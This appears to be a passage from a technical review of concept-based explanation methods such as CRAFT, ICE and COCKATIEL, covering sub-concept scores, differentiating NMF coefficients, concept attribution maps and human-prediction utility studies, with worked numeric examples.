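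With real crops, the sub-concepts' scores will seldom add up to the parent's score, even with integrated gradients or Shapley values. A crop of a canopy usually also shows some sky, and the factorization at the earlier layer reconstructs the whole activation, including the sky. The sub-concepts' scores therefore divide up the logit of the whole crop instead of the canopy's share. The two dictionaries also leave different residuals. Averaging adds another mismatch if the parent's score is averaged over all the crops and the sub-concepts' scores over only the top 10%. A sub-concept with a Sobol index of 0.3 therefore does not account for 30% of its parent's importance, and ranking parents and sub-concepts in one list would be misleading.

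One can find a sub-concept's share of its parent by explaining the parent's coefficient u_j instead of the logit. Integrated gradients would divide u_j among the sub-concepts, and multiplying each share by v_j · w would convert it into a contribution to the logit. These contributions would add up to the parent's contribution if the sub-concepts reconstructed the earlier activation exactly and u_j were zero without them.

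### Has anyone validated the scores of sub-concepts?

No study appears to have tested importance scores for CRAFT's sub-concepts. The CRAFT paper's deletion and insertion tests don't test sub-concepts separately, and its two human tests of splitting concern only whether the groups of crops make sense. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, note that CRAFT provides no way to measure how much a sub-concept contributes to a concept.

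Their own method does measure such connections, but between concepts it finds by k-means at each layer. It extends TCAV by replacing the logit with the distance between an image's activation at the later layer and the center of the later concept's cluster. The slope of this distance along the earlier concept's vector shows whether adding a little of the earlier concept moves the activation closer to that center. In a VGG16 network, for example, the method linked "wheels" and "asphalt" at one layer to "wheel on the road" at the next.

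Kowal and colleagues checked these links by comparing the average strength of the paths from concepts to a class with the logit for that class. A positive correlation supports the links as a whole, but it can't confirm the strength of any one of them. It also provides little evidence about Sobol indices for NMF sub-concepts, because those are a different score for different vectors.

For now, ranking concepts at the last layer is safer because contributions there are exact, and sub-concepts are better used to understand what a highly ranked concept contains. A user who needs a score for a sub-concept can remove it at the earlier layer and measure how much the parent's coefficient and the logit change. If the logit falls but the parent's coefficient does not, the sub-concept affects the class through another concept or the residual.

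## How can a concept be located in an image or a text?

CRAFT averages the grid of activations into one vector, which discards a concept's location. It recovers the location with a concept attribution map, a heatmap of the regions that raise or lower the coefficient u_i. An ordinary class heatmap can start from the derivative of the logit with respect to each pixel, which any deep-learning library computes. A concept map needs the derivative of u_i, which comes from solving a least squares problem with the constraint u ≥ 0. A solver takes many small steps to find the solution, and differentiating through all of them would be slow and take a lot of memory.

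### Why the pseudo-inverse fails

Without the constraint there would be a simple formula. The pseudo-inverse of the dictionary gives the coefficients with the smallest squared error,

u = aV(VᵀV)⁻¹

and the derivative would be the matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹ for every image. Fel and colleagues reject this shortcut in the CRAFT paper because it ignores the non-negativity that defines NMF.

Suppose a dictionary has v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (1, 1). For the activation (3, 1), the pseudo-inverse gives coefficients of 2 and 1. Neither is negative, so the constrained problem has the same solution. For (1, 2), the pseudo-inverse gives −1 and 2, which reconstructs the activation exactly by subtracting concept 1. When coefficients can't be negative, the best solution is 0 and 1.5. The pseudo-inverse therefore gets both coefficients wrong, and a map based on it would show a location for concept 1 even though the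 image doesn't contain it. Cases like this are common, since many NMF coefficients are zero.

### The conditions at the solution

The constrained coefficients have no such formula, but they do satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For every concept i,

(uVᵀ − a) · v_i = ū_i

u_i ≥ 0, ū_i ≥ 0, and u_i ū_i = 0

The new quantity ū_i, called a dual variable, is the rate at which half the squared error would grow if the solver used slightly more of concept i. The last condition prevents u_i and ū_i from both being positive. A concept with a positive coefficient is active, and its dual variable is zero because its coefficient is already optimal. An inactive concept has a coefficient of zero and usually a positive dual variable, which means only a negative coefficient would reduce the error further. For the activation (1, 2), the rebuilt activation is (1.5, 1.5), so ū_1 = 0.5 and ū_2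 = 0.

### Differentiating without a formula

The implicit function theorem makes it possible to differentiate a quantity that is known only through an equation. If z² = a, for example, then a small change in a must satisfy 2z dz = da, so dz/da = 1/(2z), and nobody has to write down the square root. In general, if F(z, a) = 0 and the matrix ∂F/∂z is invertible, then

dz/da = −(∂F/∂z)⁻¹ ∂F/∂a

In this problem, z consists of the coefficients and the dual variables, and F consists of the two KKT equations. For a fixed dictionary, a small change da in the activation must satisfy

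(du Vᵀ − da) · v_i = dū_i

ū_i du_i + u_i dū_i = 0

For an active concept, ū_i is zero and u_i is not, so the second equation gives dū_i = 0. For an inactive concept with a positive dual variable, it gives du_i = 0, so a small change in the activation leaves the concept absent. The first equation then reduces to ordinary least squares on the active concepts. If the matrix V_S contains only their vectors, and these are linearly independent, the derivative is

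∂u_S/∂a = V_S(V_SᵀV_S)⁻¹

with one column for each active concept, and zero for all the others. In other words, the pseudo-inverse gives the right derivative as long as it includes only the active concepts.

| Activation | Coefficients | Gradient of u_1 | Gradient of u_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 and 1 | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 2) | 0 and 1.5 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Although v_1 has no negative entries, the first row contains a −1 because the two vectors overlap. Raising the second entry of the activation increases the coefficient of concept 2. Concept 2 also adds to the first entry, so the coefficient of concept 1 falls. Pixels can therefore lower a concept's coefficient by making another concept a better fit.

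### Where a concept switches on

As long as concept 2 is active, the coefficient of concept 1 in this example is max(0, a_1 − a_2), where a_1 and a_2 are the two entries of the activation. Where the entries are equal, as in (2, 2), u_1 and ū_1 are both zero, so the equation ū_1 du_1 + u_1 dū_1 = 0 places no restriction on either change. The matrix ∂F/∂z is then singular and the theorem doesn't apply. The coefficients are continuous there, but as a_1 rises past a_2, the gradient of u_1 jumps from (0, 0) to (1, −1), and that of u_2 from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1).

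An activation rarely lies exactly on such a point, and ReLU layers have the same kind of kink. But maps can be misleading near the point. At (1.99, 2), the gradient map of concept 1 is blank, although a slight change to the image would introduce the concept. At (2.01, 2), the gradient has its full size, but the coefficient is only 0.01. If the software stretches every heatmap to the same color range, this trace of a concept looks as prominent as one that fills the image. Printing the coefficient beside the map prevents that misreading. SmoothGrad also softens the jump, because its noisy copies of the image fall on both sides of it.

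### Why the dictionary has to stay fixed

Fel and colleagues write their implicit formula for the coefficients and the dictionary together, which makes the matrix to invert singular everywhere, not only at the switch points. Doubling a concept's vector and halving its coefficients leaves the product UVᵀ unchanged, so every solution belongs to a continuous family of equally good ones. Suppose one coefficient times one vector entry has to equal 6, and the current solution is 2 × 3. If the target rises to 6.6, the coefficient could rise to 2.2, the vector entry could rise to 3.3, or both could change a little, so the derivative of the coefficient has no single value. An iterative solver may still return one of the possible answers, but the choice would be arbitrary.

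CRAFT's maps avoid the difficulty because CRAFT fixes the dictionary before explaining a new image. Differentiating the dictionary too, to see how it depends on the training crops, would at least require fixing the length of each vector.

### CRAFT's solver

The usual NMF software, scikit-learn, returns coefficients and vectors but no dual variables. Fel and colleagues therefore wrote their own solver, based on the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). The method keeps two copies of the coefficients and repeats three steps:

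1. Find the first copy by minimizing the squared error, without the constraint but with a penalty for straying from the second copy.
2. Find the second copy by replacing negative values with zero.
3. Add the difference between the copies to the dual variables, which pushes the copies closer together in the next round.

At convergence the two copies are equal, so the coefficients fit the activation and satisfy the constraint. The solver alternates between U and V in this way during the factorization. Starting from scikit-learn's result makes the dual variables converge considerably faster.

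The first step and the implicit derivative both require solving a system of linear equations. CRAFT solves these systems with the conjugate gradient method, which approaches the solution through repeated matrix-vector products and so avoids computing the inverse of ∂F/∂z.

Much of this method is optional when the dictionary is fixed. The first KKT condition gives the dual variables directly from any accurate solution, and computing the derivative for the active concepts means solving at most 25 equations in 25 unknowns, which a computer does almost instantly.

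### From the activation to the pixels

CRAFT uses the chain rule to differentiate each concept's coefficient u_i with respect to the pixels. It first computes the vector ∇_a u_i, then holds it constant and differentiates the single number g(x) · ∇_a u_i with respect to the pixels. This takes one backward pass through the encoder per concept, or 25 in all. Differentiating forward from the pixels would take one pass for each of the roughly 150,000 numbers in a 224-by-224 color image.

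Any gradient-based heatmap can use the result. In their illustrations Fel and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which works on the grid of activations instead of single pixels. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid to get a weight for each entry of the activation, takes the weighted sum at every position, and replaces negative sums with zero. If it uses the layer that CRAFT factorized, the map has a simple form. Writing A(p) for the activation at position p, the value there is, up to a constant factor,

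max(0, A(p) · ∇_a u_i)

Suppose the grid has only two positions, with activation (5, 0) on the left and (1, 2) on the right. Their average is (3, 1), so the gradients of the two coefficients are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Before negative values are set to zero, the map of concept 1 is 5 on the left and −1 on the right, and the map of concept 2 is 0 on the left and 2 on the right. The maps average to 2 and 1, which are the concepts' coefficients, so each map divides its coefficient exactly among the positions. This holds for any image because the coefficients are a linear function of the activation as long as the same concepts stay active.

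### Coefficients at every position

ICE doesn't need a derivative to locate a concept. Zhang and colleagues leave out the averaging and factorize the activation at each position separately, so the coefficients of concept i form a grid. They rescale the grid to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image, and highlight the regions above 0.5. Because the rescaling gives every map a maximum of 1, it causes the problem described above for faint concepts. ICE largely avoids this problem by illustrating each concept with images that contain a lot of that concept.

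ICE stacks the vectors from all positions in one matrix, so the factorization gives the same vector the same coefficients wherever it occurs. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues object that the resulting concepts depend on position, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. That could happen only if the network gave the two kinds of grass different activations.

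A more serious limit is that each position in a late layer responds to a large part of the image. A high coefficient in one cell of the grid shows where the network stores the information, which is often but not always the part of the image the information came from. The "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2 are an extreme case. For a picture of a rabbit, a grid of their coefficients would highlight the background, while a map based on masking would highlight the rabbit.

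### Masking parts of the image

Occlusion and RISE can locate concepts too if they track a coefficient instead of a logit. For each masked version of the image, the user runs the encoder again and solves the least squares problem again. With occlusion, the score of region j is

u_i(x) − u_i(x without region j)

RISE averages u_i over randomly masked versions in which region j is visible. Fel and colleagues point out that CRAFT supports such methods because they require only the coefficients. The amount of computation is moderate: occlusion with a 7-by-7 grid takes 50 runs of the encoder, and those runs produce all 25 maps because each solution contains all 25 coefficients.

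In the two-position example, suppose that masking one side sets its activation to zero and leaves the other unchanged. Masking the left side gives an average activation of (0.5, 1) and coefficients of 0 and 0.75. Masking the right side gives an average activation of (2.5, 0) and coefficients of 2.5 and 0.

| Method | Concept 1, left | Concept 1, right | Concept 2, left | Concept 2, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
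| Gradient map, before removing negative values | 5 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| ICE's coefficients | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Occlusion | 2 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

All three methods place concept 1 mainly on the left and concept 2 mainly on the right, but they differ in the weaker values. ICE cannot show that the right side lowers concept 1, because its coefficients are never negative. Occlusion assigns the left side some importance for concept 2, because removing that side switches concept 1 off and makes concept 2 fit less well. Occlusion measures the effect of a real change in the input, so it doesn't depend on a gradient that may be accurate only near the original input. However, as with ACE's segments, the filler can leave artifacts in the activation.

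### Locating a concept in a text

*COCKATIEL*, the version of CRAFT for text, uses occlusion. It factorizes a layer near the output of RoBERTa, a language model, after adding a ReLU to keep the activations non-negative. It then removes one word at a time, by replacing the word's token with zero, and records how much each concept's coefficient falls. It colors each word by the concept the word affects most, using darker shades for larger effects. Removing whole clauses instead gives a coarser map that is sometimes easier to read. *COCKATIEL* uses occlusion partly because it needs no assumptions about the attention layers between the words and the factorized layer.

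As written, the formula in the paper fits each concept to the activation alone:

u_i = the value u ≥ 0 that minimizes ½ ‖a − u v_i‖²

This differs from fitting all the concepts together. With the dictionary above, suppose that removing a word changes the activation from (3, 1) to (2, 0), a loss of one unit of v_2. When the concepts are fitted together, their coefficients change from 2 and 1 to 2 and 0, so the word belongs to concept 2 only. When each is fitted alone, the coefficients change from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1, so the word appears to evoke both concepts equally. Fitting the concepts together for each shortened text would separate them and take little extra computation.

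The paper also tests the locations, using 994 beer reviews in which people had marked the passages about four aspects of the beer. The model had learned only to predict whether the overall rating was above 3. For each aspect, the researchers selected the concept whose highlighted words best matched the marked passages. Precision is the percentage of highlighted words that lie in the passages, recall is the percentage of the passages that the concept highlights, and F1 combines the two. With 20 concepts, the results were:

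| Aspect | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 67.5 | 71.4 | 69.4 |
| Aroma | 34.1 | 42.3 | 37.7 |
| Palate | 24.8 | 46.7 | 32.4 |
| Taste | 36.1 | 73.3 | 48.4 |

The average F1 was 47, compared with 40.9 for the best of five methods that train a new model to select passages. The locations are still rough, since for every aspect except appearance about two thirds or more of the highlighted words lay outside the marked passages. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the concepts using the same reviews they tested on. The results show that the dictionary contains a concept that roughly matches each aspect, but not that a user would recognize it without the annotations.

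### Regions, patches and constants

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, avoid the optimization by measuring a concept's presence differently. A user supplies examples with and without the concept, and the method compares a new activation with both groups:

density(a) = average of κ(a, a⁺) − average of κ(a, a⁻)

Here a⁺ and a⁻ are the activations of the two groups of examples, and the kernel κ increases as two activations get closer. One can then apply any attribution method to the density instead of the logit. With a smooth kernel, the density has a gradient everywhere, so it has no switch points. For a factorized concept, one could use the crops with high coefficients as positive examples and the crops without the concept as negative ones. The map would explain resemblance to those crops, which isn't quite the same as the coefficient used in the importance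 score.

A more recent method works with patches. Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heatmaps*, run overlapping patches 70 pixels wide through an encoder one by one and compute NMF coefficients for each. They set coefficients below a threshold to zero, combine the rest into a graph with one node per concept, and train a graph attention network to classify the image from it. The location score of a patch is

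Σ_i (coefficient of concept i in the patch) × (importance of concept i)

The importance of a concept is the summed absolute gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to the numbers in its node. Hossain and colleagues treat the coefficients as constants because, they say, non-negative least squares is not differentiable. But the derivative exists everywhere except at the switch points, and CRAFT had already computed it. The simplification does little harm here because the method takes locations from the patches and does not trace coefficients back to pixels.

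Patches have an advantage over ICE's grid because the encoder processes each one separately, so nothing outside a patch can influence its coefficients. But the locations are coarse, the edge of a patch may cut an object in two, and the encoder has no context to help it recognize a fragment. Because the importance is an absolute value, a patch can also score highly for a concept that counts against the class. Hossain and colleagues illustrate the locations with one picture each of a melanoma, a mole and an ambulance. Their deletion and insertion tests evaluate the ranking of the concepts, not the positions of the patches.

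*ConEx* (2026) again uses a grid. It reduces each concept to one weight per channel of the network, where a channel is one entry of the activation across all positions, and uses these weights to make a map that highlights regions matching the concept. It then divides the map by the highest value for the center of the concept's examples, instead of by the maximum in the image, so faint concepts stay faint and brightness can be compared across images.

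### What evokes a concept and what drives the class

A concept attribution map doesn't involve the head. It would look the same if the head ignored the concept completely. With a linear head, the link between concept maps and the class can be written out. If r is the residual,

gradient of the logit = Σ_i (v_i · w) × (gradient of u_i) + gradient of (r · w)

where all the gradients are with respect to the pixels. The effect of a concept on the logit thus multiplies its map, and may cancel it or reverse its sign. In the two-position example, let the class weights be (1, −1). Concept 2 then has an effect of 1 − 1 = 0, yet its map still highlights the right side. Nothing about the map reveals that those pixels can't affect the class through concept 2.

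The ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut as a shovel. CRAFT's maps show where the photograph contains dirt and ski pants, the two concepts CRAFT scored as most influential. According to Fel and colleagues, the network mistook the astronaut's pants, which it had probably never seen in training, for ski pants. The map supports the claim that these pixels evoke the ski-pants concept. The claim that this concept led to the "shovel" classification rests on the importance score, and the map would be just as convincing if that score were wrong.

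Masking the pants would test both the map and the explanation of the error. If the ski-pants coefficient falls but the shovel logit doesn't, the map is right but the explanation is wrong. If both fall, the explanation gains support, although the mask may also have removed other concepts in the same place.

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared the two kinds of map by computing integrated gradients for the concept density and for the class probability on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds. The correlations between the two were below 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets. Noise in pixel scores would also lower these correlations, but it can't fully explain them, because the maps for two related digit concepts, loops and curves, had a correlation of 0.71.

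A concept vector may respond to something outside the object it is named after. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows a map for a vector trained to detect buildings. The map strongly highlights the upper left corner of the picture, possibly because the vector responds to sky. Such a map could be accurate, and a user who dismissed it as noise would miss that the "building" concept is partly a concept of outdoor scenes.

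### How accurate are the maps?

Recent tests mostly compare concept maps with regions that people have outlined. These tests use concepts derived from labelled examples rather than from NMF, so they are indirect evidence about CRAFT. The CRAFT paper doesn't compare its maps with outlined regions.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, tested six concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict named concepts and then predict the class from them. Five of the six detected the concepts with an accuracy of at least 95% on all three datasets. To test the locations, the benchmark measures how much of a map's positive attribution lies inside the outlined region:

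score = (positive attribution inside the region) / (all positive attribution)

Each cell below gives the range across the six models. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a finer map of gradients.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet (parts of objects) | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
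| Pascal-Part (parts of objects) | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

Most of the attribution therefore lay outside the region in nearly every case. The low scores on the last two datasets partly reflect small parts, since a map spread evenly over the image would score only the region's share of the area. The dependence on the attribution method is a bigger problem for comparing models. On the bird images, one model came last with Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM but tied for first with input times gradient. A map from a single method is therefore weak evidence of where a network detects a concept.

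*Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same spreading in individual pictures of birds. The map for "grey leg" covered the whole body of a nuthatch, and a map for "blue crown" highlighted an area around the leg. Birds of one species have the same legs and crowns, so a network can often infer one part from another. These maps may correctly show that the network uses the wrong evidence for a concept, or they may be wrong about which evidence it uses. Comparing the maps with outlined regions can't distinguish these two cases.

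Changing what an attribution map explains can make the map more accurate. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) applied nine attribution methods to concepts in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a transformer that processes images and text as tokens, which are image patches or pieces of words. When the maps explained similarity to the concept's general vector, their F1 against outlined regions in everyday photographs ranged from 0.35 for RISE to 0.49 for LIME and SHAP. Grad-CAM scored 0.37. A map for "person" gave a lot of weight to jars and pans, which often appear near people in photographs. When Goldberg and colleagues replaced the general vector with the average of the image's most strongly activated tokens, the F1 stayed the same or improved for all nine methods.

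Their measurements are also relevant to grids like ICE's. They compared the activations of tokens that belong to a concept with those of tokens from images without it. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the concept's tokens had a higher activation than 98% of the others. Detection worked best using only the strongest 5–10% of a concept's activations. The brightest part of such a map is therefore a fairly reliable sign that the concept is present, but its outline is a poor guide to how far the concept extends. Sparse autoencoder features were an exception, as their results hardly depended on the cutoff. NMF coefficients, which are often zero, may behave similarly, but Goldberg and colleagues did not test them.

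When concepts have no labels, the outlined region has to be chosen another way. For discovered concepts, *CFM* (2026) keeps the brightest pixels that together account for 90% of a concept's activation. It then divides the area this region shares with a labelled part by the total area the two cover. It averages this ratio over the images that contain either the concept or the part, and matches each label with the concept that fits it best. The same procedure would work for CRAFT, but it would favour larger dictionaries, which have more chances of a good match.

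A test against outlines still measures whether a concept matches a human category. To check whether a map shows what evokes the concept, one can grey out regions of the image, starting with the brightest on the map, and compare how quickly the concept's coefficient falls with how quickly it falls when random regions are greyed out. This requires no labels, and the building detector that responds to sky would pass if its map were accurate.

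## Do the scores and maps help people understand a classifier?

A ranking of concepts can do well in every deletion test and still be of no use to its reader. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues therefore tested whether people who had studied the explanations could predict the classifier's answers for new images. They followed the protocol of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a benchmark that had been used to test heatmaps on 1,150 online participants.

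### Predicting the classifier's answers

Each participant went through three sessions. In each one, the participant studied five images with the classifier's predictions and an explanation of each, then guessed its predictions for seven new images. No explanations appeared during the test, since an explanation of the answer "wolf" could give that answer away. The score of a method is

utility = (average accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (average accuracy of people trained without them)

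A score above 1 means the explanations helped. The participants were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, paid $1.40 for five to eight minutes. They had to pass a practice session, a quiz and attention checks, and each saw only one kind of explanation.

The first of three tasks uses images of huskies and wolves to test whether people notice a classifier's bias, such as recognizing wolves by the snow around them. The second uses leaves from a paleobotanical dataset, which are too hard for untrained people to classify. The third uses two similar ImageNet classes, red fox and kit fox, to study complex failures. Each cell gives the utility score, followed by the average accuracy.

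| Explanation | Husky vs wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (62%) | 1 (75%) | 1 (60%) |
| CRAFT | 1.53 (94%) | 1.15 (86%) | 0.87 (52%) |
| CRAFT's concepts without maps | 1.38 (85%) | 1.12 (85%) | 0.88 (53%) |
| ACE | 1.15 (71%) | 1.05 (79%) | 0.78 (47%) |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 (82%) | 1.10 (83%) | 0.90 (54%) |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 1.20 (74%) | 1.13 (85%) | 0.93 (56%) |

CRAFT's clearest success was husky versus wolf, where participants were already 91% accurate after the first five examples. Utility scores can't be compared between tasks because the highest possible score depends on how well people do without help. That maximum is 1.62 for husky versus wolf but only 1.33 for leaves. CRAFT closed 86% of the gap between unaided and perfect accuracy for husky versus wolf, and 44% for leaves.

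For husky versus wolf, Fel and colleagues report 32 people in the CRAFT group, 22 in the group without maps and 22 in the ACE group. These add up to 76, but the paper gives a total of 84. The group sizes for leaves (32, 31 and 24) and foxes (22, 26 and 31) match the reported totals of 87 and 79. The eight unexplained participants are unlikely to change the result of the first task, since the CRAFT group was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the next best.

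CRAFT's lead over the heatmaps on leaves is much less certain. People were only about one point more accurate with CRAFT than with SmoothGrad. With 32 people answering 21 questions each, CRAFT's average has a standard error of at least 1.3 points from chance alone. The paper also lists only the three concept groups as new participants, so the heatmap scores and the baseline apparently come from the earlier benchmark. Differences in recruitment could affect comparisons with the earlier participants, but not comparisons among the concept groups.

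### What the comparison can show

Comparing CRAFT with its version without maps shows how much the maps themselves help. They added almost ten points on husky versus wolf, less than two on leaves, and nothing on foxes. The husky versus wolf task largely involves working out whether the classifier uses the animal or the background, which a map shows directly. Grad-CAM also did well on that task.

The study compares CRAFT and ACE only as whole methods. CRAFT replaces ACE's segments with crops, k-means with NMF, and TCAV scores with Sobol indices, and any of these changes could have helped. No group saw the same concepts ranked by a different estimator, so the study can't show that Sobol indices helped anyone. Testing the ranking would require showing CRAFT's concepts to one group in Sobol order, to another in order of contribution, and to a third in random order.

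Accurate predictions don't validate the importance scores either. A participant who wrongly believed that the classifier recognized police vans by the asphalt could still predict "police van" correctly most of the time, because nearly all the pictures show asphalt. Only unusual images, such as a police van on grass, would reveal the mistake. A utility test therefore needs images that separate concepts that normally occur together.

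### Why the fox task failed

Fel and colleagues concede in their abstract that no current method, including their own, helps on the third task. The groups shown concepts did worse than people without explanations. Accuracy in the CRAFT group fell from 56.5% in the first session to 49.4% in the third, and the ACE group averaged 47%, where chance is 50%. The concepts may have led people to abandon a rule of thumb that worked slightly better.

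The 2021 benchmark lists three possible reasons heatmaps fail on this task: they may be unfaithful to the classifier, they may be too complex, or the regions they highlight may look too similar in the two classes. The third reason could also apply to concepts. If the top concepts for both foxes are ears and fur, the participant still has to see how one fox's ears differ from the other's, and a few crops may not show this clearly.

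This result also weakens a hypothesis in *Sparks of Explainability*, which suggests that heatmaps are good enough for finding simple biases but fail in complex cases because they show only where a classifier looks. CRAFT's concepts were meant to add what it sees there, but the fox task remained as hard as before. *Sparks of Explainability* also raises the possibility that the classifier uses visual strategies too unlike human ones, in which case better explanations alone might not be enough.

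CRAFT may also have explained the wrong output. Its Sobol indices measure what changes the logit of one class, but participants had to predict which of two classes would have the higher logit. Scores for the difference between the two logits, like those of Visser and colleagues for beagles and foxhounds, fit that task better. Visser and colleagues check their rankings by removing the top two concepts for 202 pairs of classes and comparing the effect on the logit difference with the effect of removing random or globally important concepts. They remove a concept's direction from the original activation, which leaves the residual in place. Nobody appears to have repeated the fox task with such scores, so it is unknown whether they would help people.

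### Later tests with people and language models

Two tests of text classifiers also ask whether someone can predict the output, but neither isolates the importance scores.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced human participants with language models, which made it affordable to test thousands of combinations of classifier, dataset and explanation. The language model reads a description of the task and the important concepts for each class, sometimes studies examples, and then predicts the classifier's output for new texts. Accuracies are comparable only within the same setting, so *ConSim* counts how often each method beats each of the others. NMF came first overall, ahead of sparse autoencoders and ICA. PCA and a related method, singular value decomposition, did worse than no explanation. The order was similar with GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models.

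Poché and colleagues use gradient times input at the penultimate layer for every dictionary, citing the optimality theorem. The scores strongly affect which concepts reach the language model, since a dictionary can contain 500 and the prompt includes only those above a threshold. But the study compares dictionaries, not estimators. They also define a concept's importance for a class as its highest score in any image or text of that class, so a concept that matters a lot in one unusual text can rank above one that matters moderately in every text.

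Explanations made a clear difference only when the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini could apparently solve the task itself and ignore the concepts. Human participants can do the same when they know the classes, which is a reason to include tasks like the leaves. Adding explanations of individual texts to the class-level ones brought no visible benefit, unlike CRAFT's maps on the husky-versus-wolf task. Poché and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved that people would rank the methods in the same order. The models they used to simulate people date from 2024, and a stronger model might make better use of the details.

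*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested how well people could predict a classifier's output from explanations. They were correct for 98.3% of beer reviews and 86.7% of news items with ECO-Concept, the paper's own method, and for 83.3% and 78.3% with ConceptSHAP, which uses Shapley values. Participants could see the explanations while predicting, so part of the accuracy may come from explanations that reveal the classifier's output. The two methods also find different concepts, so the difference in accuracy is only weak evidence about Shapley values as an importance score.

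Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, find concepts with a segmentation model and let each concept span several directions in activation space instead of one. They split the logit exactly into contributions from the concepts and a separate contribution for whatever the concepts leave out. Their study with people tests only whether the concepts are understandable. As with CRAFT, the evidence that the scores are right is computational, in this case from C-Deletion and C-Insertion. They report better results than earlier methods for both the understandability of the concepts and the scores.

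### Grouping images by their most important concept

People who want to understand a classifier's mistakes need to know which concept mattered in each image. In their 2023 paper, Fel and colleagues use local scores to identify that concept. They factorize the penultimate layer with NMF and score the concepts with integrated gradients, which equal the concepts' contributions at that layer. They then group the images by their highest-scoring concept. A concept's prevalence is its group's share of all the images, and its reliability is the classifier's accuracy within the group.

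A strategic cluster graph displays the groups. Each image is a point colored by its top concept. UMAP, a method that compresses long lists of numbers into two dimensions, places images with similar scores close together. Images that look quite different may therefore be neighbors if the classifier recognized them in a similar way. For "espresso", the classifier recognized the images in the largest group mainly by the coffee in the cup. In smaller groups, it relied on foam, latte art, transparent cups or the cup's handle.

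For "lemon", the peel-texture group contains 90% of the images. In the other groups, the classifier relies on the wedge shape of a cut lemon, green objects hanging on a tree, or a pile of round, yellow objects. Predictions based mainly on the pile are worth checking, because its reliability is 40%. The same concepts may explain why the classifier wrongly called some images lemons. For example, an orange shares the peel texture, and a cathedral roof has the wedge shape.

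These explanations are plausible, but Fel and colleagues present them as illustrations and don't test them by changing the images. A simple test would be to remove the wedge concept from the roof's activation and check whether the classifier still predicts "lemon". A concept's low reliability doesn't prove that the concept causes the errors. Pictures of piles may be hard to classify because each lemon is small or partly hidden, and the classifier might do even worse without the concept.

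The percentages can be imprecise for rare concepts. If the graph contained 300 lemon images, the three smaller groups would together have only 30 of them, an average of ten each. A reliability of 40% measured on ten images has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Printing the number of images next to each reliability would keep readers from trusting such figures too much.

The groups also depend on the estimator. In the example with concepts A, B and C, the image belongs to A's group by contribution but to C's by Sobol index, even though C counts against the class. Signed scores are better for a graph meant to show how the classifier recognizes an object. Because only the highest score determines the group, contributions of 5.1 and 5.0 lead to the same group as 5.1 and 0. The position on the graph reflects some of this difference, but prevalence and reliability do not.

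### Does the top concept carry enough information?

*Conceptualizing Concept Drift*, a paper from the April 2025 ESANN conference, provides some evidence on how much this simplification loses. In it, Roberts, Hinder and colleagues use CRAFT's scores to explain how a stream of images changes over time. ("Concept drift" is the standard term for such a change and is unrelated to concept vectors.) They train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell from an image's activation whether the image came before or after the change. They extract ten concepts from each period, compute Sobol indices for all 20 on every image, and count how often each concept ranks first in each period.

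A random forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient scores are useless. Sobol indices need only the forest's outputs, so they are a natural choice, although occlusion would work too.

The researchers created the change by randomly assigning each image class to the first period, the second or both. They did this 50 times, using two streams of 500 images, one of food and one of wolves and foxes. To test the top concept, they predicted an image's period from that concept alone, choosing the period in which it ranked first more often. They also ran the forest on activations rebuilt from the top concept or from all 20 concepts. Each cell shows the accuracy, followed by the agreement with the original forest.

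| Prediction from | Food | Wolves and foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Original forest | 81.5% | 79.0% |
| Identity of the top concept | 78.8% / 82.9% | 77.2% / 84.8% |
| Activation rebuilt from the top concept | 76.4% / 85.0% | 75.1% / 85.1% |
| Activation rebuilt from all concepts | 77.3% / 88.9% | 76.7% / 88.6% |

The top concept alone thus retained most of the information the forest used. In one example, red wolves and Arctic foxes appeared only before the change, and white wolves and grey foxes only after it. The concepts that ranked first in only one period showed parts of exactly these animals. Concepts for the timber wolf and red fox, which appeared throughout, ranked first in both periods. The concept ranking led to a correct finding, which the researchers could check against a known answer.

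The check doesn't show that the Sobol indices were necessary. Each concept came from the images of one period, so a large coefficient alone might have been enough to identify the period. Roberts and colleagues don't compare their result with the concept that has the largest coefficient or with a ranking by occlusion. Telling two periods apart is also simpler than choosing among a thousand classes, where the second and third concepts may matter more.

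### From a high score to a checked finding

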